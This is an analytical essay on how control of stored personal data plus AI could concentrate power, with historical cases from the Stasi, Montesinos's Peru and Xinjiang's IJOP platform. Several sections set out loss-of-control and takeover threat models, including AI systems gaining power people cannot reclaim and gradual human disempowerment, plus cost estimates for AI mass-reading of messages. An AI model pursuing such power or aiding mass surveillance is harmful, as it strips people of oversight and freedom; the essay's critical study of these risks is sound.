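# Concentration of power through control of personal data and AI

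## The argument that stored messages and AI together give power over people

Email providers, social networks, search engines and chatbot companies keep records of what their users write. Governments gather similar records through police work, intelligence services and legal demands on companies. For a long time the volume of these records protected most of the people in them, because nobody could employ enough staff to read everything. AI language models can now read text cheaply and in bulk. Some legal scholars, philosophers and technology executives therefore worry that whoever controls both the records and the models could gain power over the people whose writing they hold, and in the extreme case could govern them. A related worry is that AI systems themselves could end up with that power.

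A *user archive* is the stored messages, searches, files and chatbot conversations of a service's users. An *archive holder* is a company, agency or person able to read a user archive or decide who reads it. The definition includes those who decide because often one party possesses the data while another controls it. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, a study of competition between AI companies, Radsch (2026) distinguishes holding data from what she calls governance power, the ability to settle who gets access, on what conditions and for what purpose. For example, a government may have the legal authority to demand a copy of an archive without owning any of the servers.

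Power is harder to pin down. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B so far as A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. He also gave it a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the teacher doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

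Dahl also separates the *base* of power (the resources A could exploit) from the *means* (what A does with them, often a threat or a promise). A base has no effect until someone uses it. A user archive is a base, and a threat to publish a message from it is a means. The number of messages in an archive therefore does not measure its holder's power. However large the archive is, M is zero if nobody behaves differently.

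### What a language model does with text

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights. An operator can then give the model a conversation and an instruction, such as to list everyone the writer mentions and what the writer thinks of them, and the model generates an answer. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) distinguishes two places where such systems keep information: the weights, and external stores such as interaction logs, user profiles and searchable databases. The external stores matter more for the argument about power because a log keeps a person's exact words, often with a date and an account name, while weights retain mostly general patterns. Whoever holds an archive can run many copies of an existing model over the conversations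 at once, without training it on them, and save the answers in a form that staff can search. Some answers will be wrong, since models miss irony and invent details.

### The five steps from an archive to rule

Getting from an archive to rule over people takes five steps:

1. Collect the data.
2. Read it.
3. Act on individuals with it.
4. Do without human helpers.
5. Block correction.

Collection comes first because messages can't be read later unless someone kept them. A service that quickly deletes its users' messages, or encrypts them with keys only the users hold, has little to hand over. Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Preventing Data Authoritarianism* that rule by data depends on a continuous flow of new data. That seems right for prediction, since knowledge of people's habits and plans goes out of date, but less right for blackmail,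 since a confession from years ago can still ruin someone. An old archive can therefore still give its holder some power after collection stops.

Reading the archive lets its holder use it against a particular person. Encryption can prevent this, and so can moving sensitive conversations elsewhere. Errors can also make it fail, especially when the holder is looking for something rare. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising against the government, and that a model correctly flags 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,900 organisers and 99,900 bystanders, so only about one flagged person in eleven is an organiser. A prosecutor who has to prove each case could do little with that list without much more checking, but a ruler who mainly wants people to be afraid might not mind that it includes bystanders.

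Someone who holds another person's secrets must still act on them to change anything. The holder may use *leverage*, the ability to make someone comply by threatening exposure, punishment or loss. A gentler method is *personalised persuasion*, which adapts arguments to what the speaker knows about the person addressed. An official or a company can also refuse someone a loan or a permit. All of these methods fail if the holder cannot reach the person, or if the person has nothing to lose or takes the threat to the newspapers.

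Another step in the argument is that AI could replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that present autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. A clerk can lose a file, for example, or an officer can refuse to make an arrest. Repression does not require this step, since plenty of dictators have found willing staff. But the step is necessary for the claim that a handful of people could rule without broad support, as in an *AI-enabled coup*, where a small group seizes power with AI in place of human supporters. It fails wherever the work still needs people, for instance in prisons or in the upkeep of data centres.

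An archive holder who abuses people's data and then loses a lawsuit or an election has harmed them but does not rule them. Pistor mentions System Risk Indication, a Dutch government programme that gathered data on recipients of social benefits and used an algorithm to pick out those most likely to commit fraud in future. A court struck it down for violating fundamental rights, so correction still worked after the state had collected and analysed the data. But correction can fail even where courts remain. Joël Christoph, a technology and human rights fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, observes that people who cannot find out what data someone holds about them, or what the holder concluded from it, can hardly demand an account of the decision. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) suggest that rulers with perfect surveillance and automated enforcement might have prevented changes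 such as women's suffrage and the abolition of slavery, which required people to shift existing power structures.

The five steps in the chain are probably not independent, so multiplying their probabilities may misstate the chance that all of them succeed. If each step had a 70% chance of success, multiplying would give about 17%, but the outcome of one step can change the odds of another. A holder who can blackmail judges and journalists will find it easier to block correction, while a scandal over collection may produce stricter laws before anyone gets any further.

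### People misusing the power, and AI systems holding it

The same archive could lead to two bad outcomes. In one, a government, company or faction misuses AI to read the archive and control others, and the AI does what it is told. In the other, AI systems hold the power and people cannot take it back. This second outcome is usually called *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do.

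In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misuse from what they call autonomous causation because the two call for different safeguards. In misuse, the harmful objective comes from the user, so training a model to follow instructions more faithfully does not help and may make matters worse. In autonomous causation, the system's own sequence of decisions contributes substantially to the harm, even if the system is neither hostile nor conscious. The problem is then whether people can prevent or interrupt that sequence.

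Loss of control can also be gradual. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand consequential decisions to AI systems, lose their own influence over time, and eventually have no realistic way to restore it. They call this end state *permanent human disempowerment*, and people could reach it while remaining alive and prosperous. They also say that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep the right and the practical ability to reverse it.

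Some writers think only one of the two outcomes deserves much attention. Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, argued in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* that people should worry about who owns AI and how the owners use it, rather than fear the technology. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view and calls certain advanced AI systems de facto centres of power. The claim is about what the systems do in society, and leaves aside whether they have minds. The paper's examples include screening job applicants and determining loan approvals. These systems have real influence, but a bank can presumably withdraw its loan software, so the examples fall well short of loss of control.

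Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, so applying it to an AI system stretches it. This is tolerable because his measure does not depend on the intentions of the party exercising power. One can still compare how people behave when the system acts with how they behave when it does not.

### Data as a means of control

Pistor's *Rule by Data* (2020) is the fullest legal statement of the view. Pistor locates the value of data in "the power they confer on data controllers". She rejects the popular comparison of data with oil, because oil is scarce and useful by the barrel, while raw data are abundant and one person's are worth almost nothing. Data become valuable when a company gathers them on millions of people and can predict what those people will do. The company then sells access to its predictions or to the data, but keeps control of the data. A business that buys this access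 can predict how its customers will behave, while they learn nothing comparable about the business. Pistor argues that the contract between them then stops being a real bargain.

In the Project Syndicate piece she goes further and claims that the only reason to amass data on this scale is to control the people who produced them. That is too strong, because Google at first used its search logs to improve its search engine, according to the history by Zuboff (2019), a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. Under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash of 2001, Google began to use the logs to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service *behavioural surplus*, and the economic order built on it surveillance capitalism. She also argues that privacy has moved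 rather than eroded, contrary to the common complaint, because a few companies now make the decisions about disclosure that many people used to make for themselves.

The revenue figures show that advertisers will pay for predictions, but not how far anyone's behaviour moved, which Dahl's measure would require. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski objects instead that Zuboff's account is too narrow because it focuses on technological threats to personal autonomy and neglects monopoly, inequality and the role of law.

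The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her book *Privacy Is Power* that whoever has the data has the power, according to the summary in The Philosopher's *Privacy, Power, and the Data Economy*. If companies get the data, the wealthy will rule, and if governments get it, some form of authoritarianism will follow. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Open University's *Privacy is Power*, she wrote that Facebook and Google do not technically sell people's data and instead sell "the power to influence you". The book's thesis is false as a strict rule, because democracies have kept tax and health records for generations without becoming dictatorships. It is more plausible as a claim about what becomes possible when other restraints weaken.

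Pistor and Zuboff wrote before chatbots were common. Dorri and Zwick, of the business school at the University of California, Riverside, consider a person who talks to an AI system for years. They define *memory power asymmetry* as an imbalance that arises when one party to a relationship is far better than the other at recording, keeping, retrieving and combining their shared history, and can use that history selectively. Their new point is that this imbalance can arise without any secrecy, because the human forgets most of what was said even though both parties were present at every conversation.

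They describe the asymmetry along four dimensions: how long the record lasts, how accurate it is, how easily the holder can retrieve it, and how well the holder can combine it across topics and years. They propose four ways memory becomes power: the company can bring up past episodes selectively, it can act as the authority on what happened, the user may come to depend on the company's record, and the user's disclosures of weakness accumulate. In one example, a customer contests a loan refusal, and the provider cites archived conversations of which the customer has no comparable record.

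Dorri and Zwick treat the imbalance as real even if the company never exploits it, because people who expect a permanent record may censor themselves. If they do, keeping an archive changes behaviour, and M is above zero, before anyone makes a threat. The paper leaves open whether people hold back and how much, offering propositions for others to test and reporting no experiment. Dorri and Zwick expect the harm to be smaller where users can see and delete what the system stores.

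### Amodei's essay

Amodei follows the chain further than any of these writers, to rule without helpers or correction. His argument concerns "powerful AI", by which he means models that are more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such systems might be one or two years away, or considerably further, and he wrote that he was not claiming the dangers were certain or even likely.

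Amodei lists four tools that could help someone seize or entrench power. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have little to do with archives, but AI surveillance and AI propaganda are closely related to them. With AI surveillance, a government could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never openly said so. With AI propaganda, a personal AI agent could get to know someone over years and use that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. Amodei thinks much stronger versions of today's models could "essentially" brainwash many or most people.

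The surveillance claim extends models' existing ability to read and sort text. The brainwashing claim has weaker support. Amodei infers it from reports of "AI psychosis" and of people who treat chatbots as girlfriends, but these are little evidence of how an ordinary, wary adult would respond to years of pressure.

Amodei ranks four groups that might misuse these tools, in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI with autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their security services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around them. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they could expropriate those centres. AI companies come fourth. They have the models,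 the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei says that much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build, but that a company could use its products to manipulate its users.

Amodei answers several objections, including that nuclear weapons would deter conquest. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and that there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. He concedes that deterrence may still hold.

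Another objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. He thinks only comparably powerful AI could provide such defences, so protection would depend on a balance of power between AI developers, which may not last if each generation of AI helps to build the next. Even with a stable balance between states, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. This last point holds only if citizens could not run capable models themselves, which depends on how widely such models spread.

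His reply to the point that the Fourth Amendment already forbids mass surveillance in the United States is more concrete. It would probably be constitutional for the government to record all conversations in public places. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and assemble a picture of most citizens' loyalties. This reply depends less on future technology than his others do, because existing models can already transcribe and summarize.

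Amodei has a stake in this argument. His company, Anthropic, stores people's conversations with its Claude models, so it is an archive holder and belongs to the fourth group in his ranking. Two of his proposed defences, refusing to sell advanced chips to China and supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, also suit the interests of an American AI company. But he calls his position awkward, asks for close scrutiny of AI companies and doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for them. His stake is more of a reason to question the order of his ranking than the mechanisms he describes, which other people can check.

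### The test a claimed pathway must pass

A sceptic can accept most of this argument and still doubt its conclusion, because large companies and states have held great power before without ending people's ability to resist them. It is also uncertain whether today's leading archive holders will keep their lead. Radsch notes that economists still disagree about whether advantages in data last, particularly where people use several competing services.

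Sienicki and Sienicki turn this doubt into a requirement for anyone who claims that concentration of power leads to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Concentration does not establish either outcome by itself, they write, so the claimant has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that a company can read everyone's messages, for example, does not show that it can make anyone obey. Permanence also needs a separate argument, because a society that has not recovered after some years may still recover later. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, so a pathway that meets their requirement is coherent but may still be unlikely.

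This test applies to each of the following cases, from the paper files of the East German secret police to AI agents with access to email: which of the five steps did somebody complete, and why did correction work or not work?

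## Rule by secret files before AI in East Germany and Peru

In the late twentieth century, the governments of East Germany and Peru used private information to hold on to power without AI. East Germany kept paper files on ordinary people and relied on a huge number of people to fill them. In Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos concentrated on a much smaller group, the judges, politicians and media owners who could have stopped him, and kept receipts and videotapes of his dealings with them. Both governments got far through the five steps, but neither managed to block correction permanently.

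### The Stasi's staff and files

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic, was a one-party state from 1949 until German reunification in 1990. Its secret police was the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. By 1988 the Stasi had just over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its records until 2021. The informer figure is an estimate. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the accepted number for 1989 was 174,000 until the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it. By his figure, about one in 57 of the country's 16 million people worked for the secret police in some form.

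Informers kept their normal jobs and reported on colleagues, friends and neighbours. The Stasi chose them and generally turned volunteers away. Some agreed out of conviction and others for personal benefits, such as help in their careers. The Stasi rarely had to force anyone, as Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch note in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), so finding enough informers doesn't seem to have been the state's main difficulty, even though it needed a great many.

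The surviving documents take up 111 kilometres of shelving at the Stasi Records Archive. Officers needed a card index to find anything in them. According to the Irish Times' *Sour smell lingers in archive of ‘sword and shield’ Stasi*, the index has 41 million cards, which link real names to informers' cover names. It works well for an officer who already has a name, but it is of little use for finding everyone who ever talked about emigrating, unless somebody read all the reports and made a card for that subject. A language model can search the reports by subject, so the Stasi could have used one to find these people in files it already had.

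### From a report to a measure against a person

Informers met Stasi officers regularly and in secret to pass on what they had heard. Some tips led to an "operational case", a secret investigation of a suspected opponent. Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, laid down the procedure in *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”* (1976), also known as Directive 1/76. A case usually began with signs that someone had broken East German law, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. Officers then made enquiries about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues, and wrote a plan of measures.

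The plan could include *Zersetzung* (literally "decomposition"), the Stasi's term for covertly disrupting a person's life. Officers damaged friendships, reputations and careers by spreading stories with enough truth in them to make others suspicious. Anyone the state suspected could lose a university place, a promotion or a job, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

The Stasi relied more on Zersetzung from the mid-1970s because the West was watching East Germany more closely, according to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2025), a text from the Brandenburg state office for the legacy of the dictatorship. The party meant to keep persecuting its opponents but wanted the persecution to look less public and less brutal. The directive therefore told officers to provoke conflicts among people classed as hostile, and to exploit and deepen existing ones.

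Zersetzung depended on private information. A rumour of an affair does the most damage to a marriage already in trouble, so an officer had to know which marriages were. Zersetzung differed from leverage, which works only if the victim knows about the threat. Someone whose friends drift away for no apparent reason has received no demand to comply with. The Stasi still benefited, because that person had less time, support and credibility for opposing the state.

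It was also slow work. The Stasi-Mediathek explains that officers had to prepare each plan in detail and get it approved by the head of a department or district office. The minister or his deputy had to approve plans against organisations, groups and prominent people. The Stasi could do this to selected opponents, but hardly to everyone who complained about the government.

### Lasting effects of the informers

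Dorri and Zwick proposed that people may censor themselves when they expect a permanent record, but had no experiment to support this. East Germany offers evidence on a related question, whether surveillance changes how people treat each other. This is hard to answer by comparing places with many informers to places with few, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people were already unusual.

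Lichter and colleagues got around this with a quirk of the Stasi's organisation. East Germany was highly centralised, and its districts had no power to make laws. The Stasi's district offices, however, decided for themselves how to secure their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be alike in most respects and still have different numbers of informers. The economists compared such pairs, using a long-running survey that had first interviewed East Germans in June 1990. They assigned each person to the county where he or she had lived in 1989, before the Wall fell. In simplified form, their model is

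Y = α + βD + ν + controls + error

Y is an outcome for one person, such as trust in strangers. D is the density of informers in that person's county, and ν is a constant shared by both counties in a pair. β, the number of interest, is the change in the outcome when density rises.

A county might still have had more informers because of something peculiar to that county, such as an active group of dissidents. Lichter and colleagues therefore predicted each county's informer density from the average of the other counties in its district, which reflects the district office's practices and excludes the county's own contribution.

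An average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 inhabitants, and one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between counties) was 14 per 10,000. A county with one standard deviation more informers had these differences after reunification:

- Trust in strangers was lower by about a tenth of a standard deviation, in surveys from 2003 and 2008.
- The share of people who intended to vote was 4.5 percentage points lower.
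- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.
- Monthly income was about €84 lower among those who worked.

The effect on trust is small for any one person, but it persisted well over a decade after the Stasi had gone. It doesn't seem to come from people's shock at reading their files, because turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections and people could read their files only from 1992. Political arrests don't explain it either, since controlling for them hardly changed the results.

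The main reason for caution is that the result depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, without the border comparison, those with more informers had slightly *higher* trust. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi put more informers in places that already had more civic life. They also checked whether the counties in their border pairs had differed before East Germany existed, and found no relation between informer density and turnout, unemployment or extremist voting in the 1930s. This is reassuring, but the analysis covered only 14 districts, and some other difference between district administrations could still have played a part.

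The findings may also not apply to surveillance by software. East Germans had reason to suspect that a friend might be informing on them. A government that reads messages automatically does not need informers to do so, so people might still trust their friends but become more careful about what they write.

### The cost of reading everything

AI companies charge for text by the token, a piece of a word. Thirty tokens make a message of roughly 20 English words. Suppose that 16 million people, East Germany's population, each send 50 such messages a day:

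16,000,000 × 50 × 30 = 24 billion tokens a day

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a model could read all of this for $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year. That is 53 cents a day for each of the Stasi's 91,000 full-time employees. Prices vary widely between models, but even at a hundred times this price, the daily figure per employee would be $53, which is still less than most rich countries pay a police officer for a day's work.

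Hiring people to do the same job would be unrealistically expensive. Reading the 800 million messages a day in this example, at ten seconds each, would take about 278,000 people working eight hours a day. That is three times the Stasi's full-time staff, not counting anyone to run informers or question suspects.

The comparison overstates the machine's advantage in several ways. Most of the Stasi's employees had jobs other than reading messages. Besides inspecting the mail, the Stasi broke into apartments, ran criminal investigations and guarded government buildings. The calculation also assumes that the government already has people's private conversations, which the Stasi's informers supplied. East Germans in the 1980s mostly talked face to face, and a government today would have to obtain messages from phones or companies before a model could read them.

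A message such as "same place as last time?" means little without the earlier conversation. If the operator sends the model 300 tokens of that conversation with every message, the daily cost also rises, to $528,000, not including the model's answers.

Errors matter more than either of these costs. If the model wrongly flags one message in a hundred, it raises 8 million false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would occupy about 83,000 people, nearly as many as the Stasi employed full-time. With one false alarm in 10,000 messages, about 830 people would be enough. So automated reading saves labour only if the model is very accurate or the government doesn't much care whether it accuses the wrong people.

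After that, somebody still has to act on the results. Software can do part of this too, as it has in policing in Xinjiang, but the Stasi's Zersetzung campaigns needed people who could get close to the victims.

### Montesinos and the price of officials

Alberto Fujimori, a newcomer to politics, became president of Peru in 1990 during hyperinflation and a violent insurgency. He made Montesinos, a dishonourably discharged army officer, his adviser and head of the national intelligence service. Peru kept its constitution, elections, courts and private media for most of the next decade, but Montesinos got around them by bribing the people in charge.

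He documented this unusually well. He asked for signed receipts, had some people sign contracts, and filmed the handovers of cash. After the government fell, investigators and journalists obtained much of the material. The economists McMillan and Zoido used it in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to draw up a price list for 1998 to 2000.

| Whom he bribed | Typical monthly price | How many he needed | Estimated monthly total |
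|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Ten more votes in a Congress of 120 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | All widely watched channels | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because McMillan and Zoido lacked data for many of them, but the gap between television and everything else is too large for this to matter.

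The officials who took bribes gave up much of their independence. One congressman signed a promise to switch to Fujimori's party and take instructions directly from Montesinos. A television channel agreed to let Montesinos review its news programmes each day before they aired and to broadcast nothing about candidates without his written approval. The judges on the national elections board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitutional limit.

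Montesinos used secrets as well as money. He tapped the telephones of enemies and allies. His agents also hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the recordings for blackmail, reportedly against military officers among others.

Montesinos needed to control surprisingly few people to disable the checks on the president. In Congress, he bought 17 of the 69 opposition members, paying twelve to change sides and five to stay in their parties as informants. Someone who wanted to control a state through a user archive might likewise need only the private messages of a few dozen judges, legislators and editors, rather than all 800 million messages sent each day. Human staff could read that many without AI. AI would mainly help them find the damaging message quickly, or find out which of thousands of officials has something to hide.

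### Why television cost the most

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would not have impressed them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth alone explains their larger bribes, because the channels were deep in debt, which is said to be why their owners were willing to take bribes at all.

They give two further reasons. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress or on a court, so if one politician asked for too much, he could go to another, which kept the price down. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could broadcast the story that ruined him. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what control was worth.

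The other reason is that a government that breaks the rules has most to fear from many citizens objecting at once, and each of them will hesitate to protest without expecting others to join. They need to know both that the president is corrupt and that everyone else knows it. Television can create this shared knowledge in one evening, while a newspaper with few readers cannot.

McMillan and Zoido express the argument with a function V(M, J), the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (M = 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't) and the judiciary (J, likewise). They claim that

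V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

In words, control of the media was worth something alone and more with the courts, but control of the courts was worth nothing without the media. The claim about the courts is surely too strict, since friendly judges can be useful to a government even when the press is free. The bribes also measure only what Montesinos *believed* each institution could do to him. He dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because of its small print run, and he made the serious mistake of never buying Channel N, a cable channel with the same owners and only tens of thousands of subscribers.

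When an owner refused to sell, Montesinos could use force, but this provoked opposition at home and abroad. Baruch Ivcher owned most of Channel 2, which in 1997 began to broadcast reports on torture and on Montesinos's income. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Demonstrations followed in Lima, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru's interference with the press.

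### How the recordings bound both sides

Montesinos probably filmed his bribes partly to keep track of whom he had paid and for what, since he had more than 1,600 people to deal with. Courts don't enforce contracts for bribes, so a person who takes the money can fail to deliver. Montesinos discouraged this by paying in monthly instalments, so that anyone who defected lost the next payment. The tapes gave him another way to punish defectors, because they showed the other person accepting the cash, and he told some of his visitors that he was recording them.

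The tapes showed Montesinos too, so he could not expose one disobedient judge without exposing himself. He could carry out the threat only if he was already ruined, which made it a poor tool for everyday discipline but gave everyone a strong reason to keep the arrangement going. Fujimori could not dismiss Montesinos, who had the means to destroy him. The brothel tapes, by contrast, compromised only the people in them.

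Most of the leverage a user archive could provide resembles the brothel tapes. A company that holds an official's private messages usually had no part in what the official did, so publishing them need not implicate the company in it. The company would still risk a scandal over the leak, lawsuits and the loss of its customers' trust. That risk shrinks if it can pass the material to a journalist without being traced.

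### The fall of both governments

The Stasi's files did not prevent East Germany's collapse. Dissent grew through the 1980s even though the informer network was at or near its densest, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. Citizens first occupied a Stasi office on 4 December, in Erfurt, and stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

The most likely reason the Stasi failed to stop the protests of 1989 is that its methods worked on one opponent at a time. Secret disruption can isolate a few thousand people who each believe they are nearly alone. Once very large crowds were in the streets, demonstrators could see how many others agreed with them, and the Stasi's files on individuals no longer mattered much. The government could have stopped crowds of that size only with open violence. Soviet troops had put down the uprising of 1953, but in 1989 they stayed in their barracks.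 AI, which a modern government has and the Stasi did not, might have let the Stasi act on far more people before they found each other, but it would not have provided the troops needed to stop the crowds.

The archive then became a danger to those who had built it. Stasi officers tried to destroy their records and left behind 16,000 bags of hand-torn paper. Archivists have pieced together 1.7 million pages from 600 of these bags, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*. Since 1992 more than 1.5 million people have gained access to the files the Stasi kept on them. The archive also holds information about informers, and public bodies can ask whether people in prominent positions once collaborated.

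A single recording brought down Fujimori's government in Peru. The videotape showed Montesinos paying $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took it from his office. Two other congressmen obtained it, and one of them played it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without a subscription. The other channels eventually broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

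The leak came from someone needed to run the archive, because one man could not keep track of more than 1,600 secret deals without a bookkeeper. A ruler who replaced human supporters with AI would have fewer such people to worry about, but anyone with administrator access could still copy the system's contents. Copying is also far easier now, because an administrator can carry millions of messages on a pocket-sized drive, whereas nobody could have carried away the Stasi's 111 kilometres of paper.

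A leak does not always bring a government down. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where President Leonid Kuchma collected evidence of crimes by officials and businesspeople, whom he controlled by threatening to prosecute them. In 2000 an opposition politician released recordings that Kuchma's bodyguard had secretly made in the president's office. The recordings captured Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television and waited out the protests.

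Fujimori was weaker when his tape came out. Peru's economy had grown by only 1.2% a year since 1998, and his blatantly rigged re-election a few months earlier had already brought people onto the streets. McMillan and Zoido also think the video itself mattered. Montesinos had been able to deny newspaper reports of corruption and accuse his accusers, but viewers could now watch him hand over the money. Kouri claimed the money was a personal loan, but hardly anyone believed him. Today he could say that AI had generated the video, and at least some viewers would probably wonder if that was true.

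## Data-driven policing in Xinjiang and across China

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. The Chinese government began a crackdown there in late 2016, and by 2019 its "political education" camps held up to a million people, according to credible estimates. Police used a data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to choose many of the people they investigated. The IJOP drew on records about everyone in the region, so it could flag people whom nobody had reported, whereas the Stasi had depended on informers to notice a suspect.

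Most public knowledge of the platform comes from a phone app and a leak. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyzes the app that police and other officials used to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered a version from November 2017 and reconstructed many of its screens. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so they could see what officers received and had to fill in, but not how the central system chose people. The leaked documents, also from 2017, include four secret bulletins about the platform's use, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019 as part of the China Cables.

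### How the platform worked

The platform combined records from machines and officials under each person's national identity number. Procurement documents list surveillance cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The app's code is better evidence of what the platform received, because procurement documents only show what a government wanted to buy. The code contains alerts based on checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. Some checkpoints had "data doors", which secretly recorded the identifiers of phones people carried through them.

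Officials collected much of the rest by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government agencies, state-owned companies and public institutions to visit households regularly. Visiting officials used the app to record families' details, from height and blood type to religious and political status.

Suppose that someone fills up a borrowed car. Judging from the app's code, this would happen next:

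1. Equipment at the petrol station reads the number plate, and the driver has to swipe an identity card.
2. The platform compares the driver with the car's registered owner and finds two different people.
3. An officer receives an alert in the app, with an instruction to investigate.
4. The officer finds out the reason and picks it from a menu, which includes borrowing, renting and buying the car.
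5. The officer records whether the case seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

The platform could also flag people for using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad "too long", or having a relative with a new phone number. It sent officers to find out why a phone or identity card had dropped out of its records. Officials had a separate list of 36 "person types" to watch for, including people who seldom used their front door and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

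The rules also covered the obvious ways to avoid surveillance. The app labelled 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online from the network operator. The rules also treated giving up a smartphone as suspicious. Police could therefore visit people for encrypting their messages or moving conversations off the phone.

One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with the app already installed, and she sent him the receipt the police demanded. The authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

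A checkpoint alert for someone already on a list could include an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Alim (a pseudonym) was released after several weeks in a police detention centre. He could go anywhere for a week, but then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to keep away from public places and explained that the list changed every day. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks and stopped going to internet cafés with his friend. In Dahl's terms, the police had power over Alim even when no officer was near him, because he stayed at home when he would otherwise have gone out.

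### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. In those seven days the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The committee reported what had happened to them:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
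|---|---|---|
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| "Education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The authorities therefore locked up two-thirds of the people on the list within about a week. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities considered almost everyone on it worthy of detention or internment. That is true only if they also wanted to detain the 5,508 people in the fourth row, which is plausible from the wording but not certain.

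Two-thirds is a very high share for a system that sent alerts about electricity use and borrowed phones. The bulletin's main text gives no reasons for flagging these people, so some may have done something more serious. But officials had much stronger reasons to detain someone than to clear them. The committee called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks", and Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, added a handwritten order to intensify the examinations. According to ICIJ, the leaked documents direct officials to make arrests in almost any circumstance unless they can rule out suspicion, and most people would find it hard to prove that they won't become terrorists.

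Many of the problems in the list were ordinary data errors. People had moved away, phones were not registered under real names, and some people were using dead people's identity papers. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee treated these errors as reasons to search harder for the people on the list rather than to doubt the list.

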